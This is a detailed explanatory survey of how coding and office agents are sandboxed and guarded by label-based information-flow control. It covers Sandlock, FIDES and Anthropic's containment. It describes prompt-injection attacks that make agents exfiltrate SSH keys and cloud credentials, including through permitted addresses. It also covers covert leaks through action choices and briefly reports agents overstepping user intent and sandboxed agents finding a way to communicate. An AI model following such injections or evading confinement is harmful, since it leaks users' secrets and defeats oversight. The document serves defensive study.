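A program's system calls go to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where the security boundary lies: in a kernel the program shares with the rest of the machine, in a programming language's runtime, or around a virtual machine with its own kernel.

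Some sandboxes share a kernel with the rest of the machine, and that kernel applies extra rules to the confined program, such as blocking it from opening files outside a certain folder. Landlock and bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, and containers such as Docker's work this way. The confined program still makes system calls to the shared kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let it escape. This type of sandbox is usually the easiest to fit around a developer's existing tools.

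The best-known example of a language runtime is WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run inside another program, the runtime. WebAssembly code cannot make system calls directly. It can only use its own block of memory and call the functions the runtime provides, so if the runtime provides no function for opening files, the code cannot open any. The code shares the runtime and the kernel beneath it with the host, and a bug in the runtime could expose both. The main drawback is limited compatibility. Someone has to compile each tool for WebAssembly, and much of what a coding agent runs, such as package managers and test suites, is written for an ordinary operating system.

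A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down kernel. A program that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it would have to exploit the monitor, the program on the host that provides the virtual disk and network card. Code in the microVM can also reach any host folders the user chooses to share. The virtual machine is a stronger boundary, but it uses more memory, starts more slowly and gives the user a second environment to set up.

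Google's gVisor falls between a container and a microVM. It is an ordinary program that acts as a kernel, handling most system calls itself instead of passing them to the host. This makes system calls slower, and some tools do not work with it.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives approximate start-up times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for the microVM engine Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. An agent may run dozens of commands a minute. If it ran 40, starting a new Docker container for each would add about 12 seconds of waiting. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids most of this delay, but then every command has the same permissions.

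### One command, rule by rule

Sandlock is a shared-kernel sandbox for Linux that confines each command separately. Suppose the agent runs the altered version of city-weather's forecast.py, which uploads the user's files. The operator's rules let the script read Python's own files and the skill's folder, write to one temporary folder, and connect to the weather service. The command then goes as follows:

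1. Sandlock creates a process for the script and gives the kernel every rule that it can settle in advance, such as which folders the process may read. A supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox, attaches to the process before any of the script's code runs.
2. Python opens forecast.py. The file is in a permitted folder, so the kernel allows this.
3. The script tries to open the user's SSH key. No rule permits that folder, so the kernel returns an error.
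4. The script tries to connect to the attacker's server. The kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor, which rejects the connection because the address is not on its list.
5. The script tries a system call that a weather forecast has no use for, such as one that mounts a disk. A filter in the kernel can reject such calls outright.
6. The script connects to the weather service. The address is on the list, so the supervisor makes the connection on the script's behalf.

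The user gets a forecast and the attacker gets no files, although nobody noticed that the script had changed.

The fourth step has a small gap between time of check and time of use, during which another part of the script could change the address. To prevent this, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to connect. Sandlock also looks up the numerical address of each permitted website once, at the start, so an attacker cannot later redirect the name to a different machine.

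An operator can tighten the rules while a program runs. For example, installing a software package requires network access, but testing it usually doesn't, so the operator's code can withdraw that access when the tests begin. Sandlock can also save a program's changes to a separate copy of the files, so the user can inspect the changes before keeping or discarding them.

Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds of start-up time to a trivial command, which took about 6 milliseconds in total. Docker took 44 times as long. A database ran at full speed inside Sandlock, but sending a message through the supervisor and getting a reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That is negligible next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

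Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to an unlisted address, and Sandlock enforced its rules in all ten. The checks did not include attempts to break out of the sandbox. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not designed to defend against flaws in the Linux kernel, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code on a machine that several customers share.

### Sandbox products compared

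A product can be weaker than its type of isolation suggests. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one machine with their default settings. For each product, the table shows how many of 14 system features linked to past attacks code in the sandbox could reach, how many of 28 checks revealed something about the host (such as its disk's serial number), and how many security flaws in the underlying engine researchers published over two years.

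| Product and engine | Type | Features reachable (of 14) | Host details revealed (of 28) | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| gVisor | Program acting as kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| daytona (runc) | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 |

The type of isolation is a good predictor of the details a sandbox reveals, but not of the features that code inside it can reach. Arrakis, a microVM product, had the most reachable features, partly because it let code inside the sandbox use an interface for running further virtual machines. This count is only a rough guide to risk, because a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable. Daytona, the container product, switched off several protections that containers normally have, and an operator could not restore most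 of them without changing its source code.

The counts of published flaws also need careful interpretation. All four flaws in runc could help code reach the host, at least in some circumstances, as could three of the four in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not treat libkrun's lack of published flaws as a sign of safety, because its developers run no automated search for bugs and few outsiders seem to have looked for them. Researchers published about 3,500 flaws in the Linux kernel over the same period. Code in a container can potentially use any of those that an ordinary program can trigger, while a microVM keeps most of them out of reach.

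Engine developers generally released a fix the same day they announced a flaw, but sandbox products often took much longer to adopt new versions. Arrakis had not updated its engine since February 2025, and the default engine for self-hosted e2b had not changed for 399 days. An operator choosing a sandbox should therefore check its engine version as well as its type. Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking because operators have different priorities.

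Isolation can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly separate sandboxes found a way to communicate.

### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38.2%) were running their agents in a sandbox, while 7 had stopped using one and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. Twenty-one of those 35 said they had never considered it, which was the most common reason. Eleven knew of no good options, and nine did not think the benefit was worth the effort.

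Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine current users reported no significant difficulties.

Prasakis recruited people through professional and university contacts, and a third of those who used coding agents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers is probably lower. But the survey may also have undercounted use, because seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was enough. Counting them as users would raise the share to 33 of 68, or 48.5%.

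Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for macOS, to remove some of these difficulties. It automatically shares the current folder, copies the user's Claude Code skills and keeps login credentials outside the virtual machine. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each provided 19 of the 23 features Prasakis looked for, while three other products each provided 12. Prasakis acknowledges the bias in testing one's own product. The tests checked only whether each feature existed, and no one has measured whether SideKernel leads more people to use a sandbox.

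### Approval fatigue

Without a sandbox, the usual safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone do not show that users were careless.

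The August post has better evidence, from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than developers would at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated alternative. But the stakes were low throughout, so they don't easily explain why the testers became less careful as the prompts accumulated.

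Other research also suggests that people stop reading prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined reviewers of agent-written code. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more lenient. Better code could explain some of this, but the study also found signs of declining scrutiny in the effort reviewers put into their comments.

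Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains.

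Some products remember an approval and apply it to later requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired of answering. They also want tools to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, a developer who lets an agent delete temporary files has not necessarily agreed to every deletion it might attempt.

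A model can answer the permission prompts instead of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the results of those calls, so text injected into a web page cannot reach it directly. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught six commands that auto mode missed, so adding their decisions would have raised the total to 89.6%.

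Auto mode may do less well when an agent oversteps plausibly. The March post reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that commercial agents often make people choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control.

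Another option is to stop asking the user to approve commands that run inside a sandbox. Anthropic did this in Claude Code and reduced the number of permission prompts by 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this is safe only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

### Containment across Anthropic's products

The software developer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Willison praises Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* as an exception. This May 2026 account describes three products with different boundaries, and several failures.

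In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code inside gVisor on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. The code cannot damage the user's machine, but it also cannot work on the files there. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap to confine commands. By default, confined commands can read files and write to the project folder but cannot use the network. Without the network restriction, a command could read a secret and send it out.

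Claude Cowork is for people who may not be programmers. Anthropic decided it could not expect them to judge shell commands, so it runs the code in a virtual machine. The code can access only the folders the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

A sandbox also depends on the component that decides when to apply it. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox makes that decision for each command, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can lead it to run a command unsandboxed. The first version of Cowork had no such program, because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside because any failure of the virtual machine had made Cowork unusable, but the code that Claude writes still runs inside. MCP servers on the user's machine also run outside, so the virtual machine does not confine a malicious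 one.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found a more basic weakness in OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four enforced their file restrictions with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input, so an attacker who took control of that code could also interfere with the restrictions. Operating systems avoid this by enforcing such rules in the kernel, where ordinary programs cannot change them.

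Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that checks employees' computers for suspicious activity, but it cannot observe what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic's strongest argument for confinement comes from an exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a detector that checks tool results for injections would have found nothing. Rules that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outside address would have stopped the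 leak no matter who wrote the instructions.

Anthropic supplements confinement by inspecting the results of tool calls before they reach Claude. It does this even for tools it trusts, because a trusted tool can still fetch content that contains an injection. Checking the logs later would help little, because a successful attack would look like any other authorised call.

Anthropic also warns against trusting text just because another agent has processed it. One agent can read an untrusted page and give the main agent only a list of facts, which removes most of the original wording. But if the main agent trusts that list more than it would have trusted the page, an attacker who hijacks the reading agent can influence the main agent more easily.

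### Permitted addresses

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to use the model, so its network rules permitted that address. An outsider reported that an attacker could use this access to steal files. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox enforced its rules correctly, but the rules allowed uploads to that address.

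Anthropic now says that allowing an agent's code to contact an address also allows it to use every function available there. The company added a proxy, a program that inspects each request to Anthropic's servers and passes only those with the session's own token. This works for Cowork because only one account is legitimate, but requests to most websites can't be checked so simply.

Suppose a coding agent needs to download a library from GitHub and later upload the user's own changes. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so the same address could also receive stolen files. No simple rule allows both legitimate tasks and prevents every leak:

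| Rule | Download the library | Upload the user's changes | Leak a secret through GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block GitHub | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allow GitHub | Works | Works | Possible |
| Allow downloads only | Works | Blocked | Harder, but a download request can carry some data |
| Allow downloads, and uploads to the user's own project | Works | Works | Possible, especially if the project is public |

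The last two rules also require Sandlock to inspect the contents of each request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so Sandlock can do this only if the confined program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock decrypt the traffic. Without the certificate, Sandlock can check the destination but cannot tell a download from an upload.

Stricter rules also take work to maintain. In its March post, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host weakens the isolation. A developer whose work keeps failing has a strong incentive to loosen the rules or turn the sandbox off. According to the August post, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

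File rules have the same difficulty. An agent allowed to edit a project can usually also ruin it, and the sandbox cannot distinguish a file the user wants to delete from one the user needs. Cowork has a setting that permits editing but not deletion, which prevents some accidents but also blocks legitimate clean-up. Sandlock's option to discard changes is more flexible, but the user has to notice the mistake before accepting them.

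A sandbox around an agent's code may have no effect on its other tools. For example, an assistant that summarises email sends its messages through a mail service, which usually runs on another company's computers. A summary for the manager and a private message to an outsider both go to that service, so a rule limiting which network addresses the agent's code may contact can't block one without blocking the other.

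Wang and Zheng suggest dividing some tasks between processes with different permissions. One process could read private files but have no network access, while another could use the network but not read those files. This prevents the second process from leaking a file by itself. But if the first process passes the second a secret along with the data it needs, the sandbox would not stop it from sending both to a permitted address. Preventing that would require a rule based on where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

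## Taint labels and policy checks before a tool call

Information-flow control enforces such rules by labelling data and checking the labels before each tool call. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. Costa and colleagues later adapted it to AI agents, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental versions in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and in Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

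### Integrity, confidentiality and the join

An integrity label records how much the data is trusted. The simplest version has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records who may read the data, either by marking it public or secret or by listing the permitted readers.

Labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, and *a* ⊑ *b* means that *b* is at least as restrictive as *a*. Untrusted data is more restricted than trusted data, so T ⊑ U. Removing readers from a list makes it more restrictive, so {Ann, Bob, Cal} ⊑ {Ann, Bob}. Some labels, such as {Ann} and {Bob}, have no order between them because each permits a reader the other excludes.

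When an application combines two pieces of data, the result needs a label that respects both. This is the join, written *a* ⊔ *b*, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. The join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. The join of two reader lists is their intersection, since only someone who could read both originals should be able to read the combination. With both kinds of label together,

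(T, {Ann, Bob, Cal}) ⊔ (U, {Bob, Cal, Dee}) = (U, {Bob, Cal}).

A set of labels with such an order and join is part of a structure called a lattice. The join doesn't depend on the sequence in which data arrives, so an application can keep one running label for a whole conversation and update it with each new message.

### Assigning the first labels

The checks are only as reliable as the labels on incoming data, and those are often approximations. Costa and colleagues take an email's permitted readers to be its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. But a private repository can contain a library copied from a stranger, and an injection in that library would be labeled trusted. Digital signatures don't solve this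 problem because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, authentication establishes where text came from, not whether it is safe.

Developers also have to decide how to handle tools that supply no labels. Agent Framework treats such a tool's results as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If a developer forgot to label a web search tool, an injection in its results would pass the integrity check. Treating unlabelled results as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work, and Microsoft has asked developers which they prefer. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the system marks the result as unknown and lets the agent continue until a check depends on the missing label. If the system cannot determine the label then, it blocks the call.

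### Propagation through the model

In ordinary software, an analyser can often follow a value from one variable to the next. No comparably reliable method exists for a language model, which processes its whole context together. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that anything in the context could have influenced anything in the output. If the context contains messages *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, then

label(output) = label(*m*₁) ⊔ label(*m*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*m*ₙ).

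Tool descriptions are part of the context, so their labels also enter the join. If the output is a tool call, the call and its arguments take the joined label. The tool's result takes the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool reads. Any data the tool writes takes the same label, so untrusted text does not become trusted by passing through the agent's memory or a file.

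The rule is designed to overestimate how much untrusted input influences an agent's output. If an agent reads a stranger's email and then works out the date of next Tuesday, the date is labeled untrusted even if the email had no effect on it. A more precise rule would trace which messages affected the output. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels in one test of such tracing.

The rule also needs an accurate list of what each tool reads. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) found that labels based only on the current call can miss private data that a tool stores from an earlier call and returns later.

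### Two rules for tool calls

Before running a tool call, the application compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **The integrity rule.** A consequential call may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- **The confidentiality rule.** A call may send data to a set of recipients *R* only if every one of them may already read it. If *S* is the data's list of permitted readers, this means *R* ⊆ *S*.

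The confidentiality rule alone limits what an attacker can learn, but it does not stop an injection from taking control of the agent. The integrity rule alone lets the agent share private data with new people, as long as nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision. This is known as robust declassification, the deliberate release of secret data in a way that an attacker cannot trigger. A user who asks an agent to send a private file to a lawyer presumably means to share it, so blocking the call would only hinder the user.

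An operator can choose a different combination of rules for each tool. In their tests, Costa and colleagues applied the integrity rule to payments, bookings and password changes, but checked only the label on the call, not the labels on its arguments. They required both rules to be satisfied for adding people to a calendar event, but only one for sending an email, where they extended the confidentiality rule to reject messages containing untrusted links.

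A policy can also require the user to approve a call. In Microsoft's example for its Teams chat service, the policy allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel is already allowed to read the content. Otherwise, the user must approve the message and sees a list of the people who would gain access.

These rules do not cover the agent's final answer, which Costa and colleagues treat as inconsequential, so an injection can still change what the user reads. But the answer keeps its label, so an application could warn the user that it draws on untrusted text.

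### The email example, line by line

In the earlier example, a user asked an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. Suppose the search finds two emails, one a progress report from a colleague and one a message from an outsider that contains an injection. Suppose also that the application trusts mail from colleagues and that neither sender copied in the manager.

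| Step | Label on the new data | Context label afterwards | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) | No tool call |
| The model asks to read the emails | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) | Allowed |
| The mail tool returns the colleague's report | (T, {user, colleague}) | (T, {user, colleague}) | No tool call |
| The mail tool returns the outsider's message | (U, {user, outsider}) | (U, {user}) | No tool call |
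| The model asks to send a summary to the manager | (U, {user}) | (U, {user}) | Blocked by both rules |

The integrity rule blocks the last call because the context is untrusted, and the confidentiality rule blocks it because the manager is not a permitted reader. If the injection had worked, the model would have issued a call to send a private message to the outsider instead. That call would have carried the same label and failed both rules, regardless of how the outsider worded the email.

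But the check has also stopped the user's own task. Anyone who can get a message into the search results can cause the same failure, even without an injection.

The result would differ if both senders had copied in the manager. The context label would then be (U, {user, manager}), so the confidentiality rule would allow the summary and only the integrity rule would block it. Under the either-or policy that Costa and colleagues used for email, the summary would be sent, but a message to the outsider would still fail both rules. The remaining risk is that the injection has changed the content of the summary sent to the manager.

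Labels can also prevent leaks when there is no attacker. Microsoft describes an assistant that answers email for a user called Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the assistant has read both emails, anything it writes has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it cannot send Marco a reply without asking Alex.

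### Tools that read and send in one call

In the email example, reading and sending are separate calls, so the context label is up to date when the application checks the send call. But a single tool can do both. Kravchenko and colleagues tested one that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside party. A check of the current label would allow this call, because the agent has read nothing secret beforehand and the label would change only after the email was sent.

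One solution is to check the label that a tool call would produce before running it. If *L* is the current label and *d* is the label the tool's developer declared for the data it reads, the application tests *L* ⊔ *d*. It checks again when the result arrives, in case the tool returned something more sensitive than declared. The second check can keep that result out of the model's context, but it cannot undo actions the tool has already taken, such as sending an email.

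### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee behind these checks is explicit secrecy, which requires that changing the secret data cannot change anything an outsider can observe if the agent's actions stay the same. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues introduced it in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016) because taint trackers were widely used, but nobody had clearly defined what security they provided.

To put this in symbols, let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible versions of all the data the tools can reach, such as the user's mailbox and files. Write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ if the two versions have the same public data, though their secrets may differ. Let *g* be the function that describes the combined effect of the agent's tool calls on that data. A run that starts from *d*₁ satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every *d*₂,

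*d*₁ =_L *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂).

Suppose two mailboxes differ only in one private message, which reports in the first that a merger is going ahead and in the second that it has collapsed. If the agent forwards the message to a public mailing list, the list receives different text in each case, so the run violates explicit secrecy. If the agent instead posts "Good morning", the list receives the same text in both cases, and the run satisfies explicit secrecy.

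Costa and colleagues' formula is narrower than this description suggests, because it keeps the arguments of each call at the values they had in the actual run. If the model reads the private message and writes its contents into a new email, the formula treats those words as a constant and does not count this as a leak. The confidentiality rule does cover this case, because the argument carries the labels of everything in the context.

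Explicit secrecy does not cover information revealed by the agent's choice of actions. For example, an agent might read the message about the merger and join a public video call only if the deal has collapsed. Joining sends no private text, but anyone who knows this rule can tell whether the deal has collapsed by seeing whether the agent joins. The order of tool calls can reveal information in the same way.

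Each visible yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, so twenty choices can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities (about a million), enough to reveal a six-digit code. The integrity rule makes this leak harder to exploit, because an injection that tries to control the choices also makes the context untrusted. After that, the agent can make only the calls the operator allows in an untrusted context.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's response times or the sizes of the network packets it sends. An outsider who can measure either may be able to infer something about the data the agent is processing.

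A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent secrets from affecting public results by any route the model covers, including the choice of actions. Barthe (2026) credits it to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in *Formalization of security*. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents, because it would essentially ban every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent might have read a secret. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, also enforce something weaker than noninterference.

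*We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a range of approaches between taint tracking, which follows only data, and full information-flow control, which also follows decisions. *SPA* (2026) is closer to full information-flow control. Its agent writes a plan as a program, and every action inside a conditional branch inherits the label of the condition. Joining the video call would then carry the same restrictions as the private message. This protects more information but also blocks more actions.

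### Label creep

Under the propagation rule, the context label can never become less restrictive. This can lead to label creep, the gradual spread of restrictive labels until most later actions are blocked. It can happen quickly. Once Microsoft's email assistant has read the emails from Priya and Marco, Alex is the only permitted reader of its replies, so it needs approval to answer Priya as well, even if the answer only discusses figures that came from her.

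One of Microsoft's examples has a similar problem with integrity. An agent sorts bug reports in a public code repository and can correct obvious typos in the files. Strangers write the reports, so reading one makes the rest of the run untrusted, and the file-editing tool cannot run in an untrusted context without the user's approval. The agent therefore needs approval to fix a typo that a report points out. Frequent requests would bring back the approval fatigue that automatic checks are meant to reduce.

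The checks can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. When Costa and colleagues added them to an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, the share of office tasks it completed when no attack was present fell from 75% to 37%.

The order of actions matters because the application checks each call against the current label. An agent can send the manager a short note and then read the inbox, but if it reads the inbox first, the policy may block the note. Costa and colleagues suggest telling the agent about the labels and policies so it can plan around them. This avoids some blocks, but it can't help when the agent has to send a summary of the inbox, because it must read the inbox first.

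Kravchenko and colleagues prove that when a call fails the integrity or confidentiality rule, the agent cannot make it pass by reading more. Someone must have provided an exception in advance. In their system, an authorised person or program can approve the exact call without changing the context label, so the approval does not carry over to the next call. A trusted program can instead transform the data, for example by removing names and account numbers. The agent can also avoid the problem by doing the risky reading in a separate branch of the conversation, which returns only a restricted answer and leaves the main label unchanged.

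With these exceptions, the system completed between 64% and 91% of tasks in tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Those results depend on the policies the researchers chose. An exception that releases data is called declassification, and one that treats untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. Either can let an attack through if the person or program that grants it makes a mistake.

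### One label per session or per item

An application can reduce label creep by labelling smaller pieces of data. The simplest design keeps one label for the whole session, as GitHub Copilot CLI does. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also uses a single "current label" that summarises everything a computation has observed, but it allows part of the work to run as a separate computation with its own label.

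*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem with applying one session label to every memory an agent saves. A session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). The join of the three labels is untrusted and secret. If everything saved from the session takes that label, the agent can no longer treat the user's preference as trusted, or share it.

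AgentKernel therefore labels each memory separately, in these steps:

1. It divides the conversation into segments with known sources.
2. It extracts statements that may be worth remembering.
3. For each statement, it works out which segments support it.
4. It looks for the least restrictive label that covers those segments.

The user's preference would keep its trusted and public label, because neither the email nor the web page supports it. The weakness is in the third step, where the system will save untrusted text as trusted if it overlooks the web page as a source. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between sources. A session label avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on identifying where a statement came from.

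*PerMIT* (2026) also labels memories individually but does not infer when one deserves more trust. Untrusted text can become trusted only if the system shows it to the user and the user accepts it. The system then creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. This rule is clearer, but it depends on users reading what they approve.

Different parts of a tool result can have separate labels too. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the bank supplies the amounts and dates, but a stranger may have written the description of a payment. An application could mark only the descriptions as untrusted.

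Labels on individual fields help much less once the model has read the fields together. If the descriptions enter the context alongside the amounts, the propagation rule makes the next output untrusted, even though each field has its own label. The application benefits from the finer labels only if it keeps the untrusted fields out of the context.

### A simulation of label creep

When several agents share a task, each can have its own context and label. This could limit label creep, because an agent that never receives the secret data can continue without restrictions. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much the arrangement of the agents matters.

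The study used more than 9,000 randomly generated tasks and no language model. Each task was a set of 4 to 20 abstract tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. The researchers marked some calls as sensitive and divided all the calls among the agents. An agent that made a sensitive call, or received data from an agent labeled sensitive, was labeled sensitive for the rest of the task.

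The study connected agents through different networks. In a mesh, every agent has a direct link to every other. In a star, all messages pass through a central coordinator, which can pick up a label from one agent and pass it to the next. The study also included a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. The baseline was an ideal network for each task, which directly linked exactly those agents that had to exchange data.

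Gregory and colleagues measured lost utility as

number of sensitive-label calls ÷ total number of calls,

where the numerator includes both the calls that introduce a sensitive label and the later calls that run under one. They used the number of links as a measure of security cost, on the reasoning that someone has to monitor each link.

Networks with more direct links lost less utility. Across the nine fixed networks, the rank correlation between lost utility and density (the share of possible links that exist) was as strong as −0.96. Lost utility also rose with the average number of steps between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when 10 of the 20 calls were sensitive. With five agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, the mesh matched the ideal network, while the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3.

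Using more agents reduced the loss but also increased the number of links. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, while a mesh of 20 has 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped in every network, so it might help, for example, to put all the banking tools under one agent.

The correlation of 0.96 comes from only nine networks, regardless of how many tasks each one ran, and it follows largely from the model's assumptions. In the model, labels spread when data passes through intermediate agents, so a network with fewer intermediates will spread them less. The simulation estimates the size of this effect under those assumptions, but it is not evidence that real agents behave the same way.

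The measure of lost utility is also indirect, because it counts calls with a sensitive label rather than calls that a policy blocks. An agent that reads a secret file and saves a summary in the user's private folder may break no rule, yet both calls count as lost. If 10 of 20 calls are sensitive from the start, the measure cannot fall below 50%, even if every task succeeds. It can also understate the loss, since a task may fail because its last call was blocked, even though the other 19 were allowed.

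The number of links is a similarly rough measure of how hard a network is to secure. It counts a link that carries passwords the same as one that carries weather reports, and if an application checks messages automatically, 190 links might be little harder to monitor than 10. The simulation included no attacks, so it cannot show which network is safest.

The paper's main conclusion is that rearranging agents cannot eliminate label creep, and it does not depend on these measures. A call that needs the result of a sensitive call must take the sensitive label in any network, including the ideal one. To avoid this, the application has to relax the label or let the agent use the result without reading it.

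## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

An agent can use a piece of text without reading it, for example by forwarding an email or having another model summarise it. Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES on this idea. It applies the label checks described above, but limits label creep by keeping most untrusted text out of the planner's context.

### Variables and the quarantined model

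When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES saves the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs information from the text, it can query a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools. Willison proposed this division in 2023 and called it the "dual LLM pattern".

Take the earlier task of summarising emails for a manager, when one of the emails contains an outsider's injection. FIDES would handle it like this:

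1. The planner requests the emails. It has read only the user's request, so its context is trusted.
2. The mail tool returns the emails. The application stores each untrusted field, such as the body of a message, in its own variable. The planner receives the names of these variables along with any trusted fields.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the emails and refers to them by name.
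4. The application sends the quarantined model the planner's question and the text of the emails. It stores the answer in a new variable, which it labels untrusted.
5. The planner calls the email tool with the manager's address and the name of the variable that holds the summary.
6. The application checks the call against the policy, replaces the name with the summary and sends the email.

An ordinary agent with an integrity check would fail at the last step because it would already have read the outsider's message. In FIDES, only the quarantined model has read the message, and that model has no email tool. The manager's address comes from the user's request, so the outsider cannot change it.

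The call in step 5 is trusted even though one of its arguments is not. An operator can therefore require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message body. Label checks on an ordinary agent cannot make this distinction, because all of the agent's output gets the same label.

FIDES hides a field only if reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. In the earlier list of bank transactions, the planner would see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. The planner can also read a variable in full, but its context then takes on the variable's label for the rest of the run. The planner in *SPA* never reads stored data. It receives only a description of the data's structure and meaning, even when the data persists across several user requests.

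Microsoft's Agent Framework, which has included an experimental version of FIDES since May 2026, hides untrusted results by default. The disadvantages are that this requires a second model call and that the agent works from summaries instead of the original text. The quarantined model also answers only one question at a time, so it can't hold a longer conversation about a difficult document.

### Yes-or-no answers

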